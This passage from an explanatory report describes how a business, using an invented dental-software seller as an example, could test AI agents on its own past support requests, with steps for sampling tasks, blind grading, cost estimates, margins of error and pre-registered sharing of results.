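The guidelines' comparison of jobs is still worth borrowing. Before relying on CompanyBench, the hospital could list what its staff do, which programs they use, where they record decisions and who approves the work. The scores are fairly relevant if it wants an agent to write database queries for its finance office, but far less so if it wants one to arrange patients' appointments, where much of the information comes by phone.

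### Testing an agent on a company's own work

The hospital could get a better answer by testing agents itself. A local test doesn't need to represent other companies, and the hospital can keep control of its records if its contract with the model's developer protects them.

Suppose Pellwick, the invented seller of dental booking software, is considering two agents for its support team. It could proceed as follows:

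1. Draw 40 requests at random from the past three months. Choosing memorable ones would produce too many disasters. If the team has to leave out a request, perhaps because the customer explained the problem by phone, it should record why.
2. Restore the records to the time of each request, remove later messages, and give the agent the access that a support employee had.
3. Write down what an acceptable result needs before seeing any agent's work. A second employee should check this and add other reasonable answers.
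4. Ask colleagues who haven't seen the requests to do 12 of them. This catches impossible tasks and shows how long the work takes.
5. Run both agents three times on every task, in the harness that staff would use. Block outgoing messages and record what the agents tried to send.
6. Mix the agents' work with the colleagues' and grade it without names. Graders should note how long each repair would take and count serious mistakes separately.
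7. Give the better agent a short live trial with limited permissions, if its results are good enough.

Two agents, 40 tasks and three runs produce 240 pieces of work, and the colleagues add 12. For fairly short support tasks, the staff time might look like this:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Copying the records and setting up the programs | 40 |
| Preparing 40 tasks, at an hour each | 40 |
| Checking the standards, at 15 minutes each | 10 |
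| Colleagues doing 12 tasks, at 45 minutes each | 9 |
| Grading 252 pieces of work, at five minutes each | 21 |
| Total | 120 |

At $50 an hour, the staff time would cost $6,000. If each run cost $2, running the agents would add $480. These are rough assumptions, and harder work would cost far more. The PharmaCo study took about 14 hours of expert time per task, so a drug company might afford only ten tasks.

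A test of 40 tasks can detect a large difference between two agents, but not a small one, since a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Rare mistakes are a bigger worry, because an agent that makes no serious mistake on the test could still make one on up to about 7% of similar tasks. This is one reason to have an employee approve each message at the start of the live trial.

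The test also covers only work that customers and colleagues requested in those three months. Pellwick should keep the tasks private and rerun them when the agent's developer changes the model or the harness. It should also add new requests to the test as its products change.

Companies that ran such tests could help each other without sharing their records. Each could publish which agent and harness it used, the type of work, the number of tasks and how many the agent passed. If 20 companies used the same method, researchers could estimate how much results differ between them. Companies might prefer to publish only good results, so they would need to register their tests before running them. The published results should also list any company that registered a test but never reported a score.
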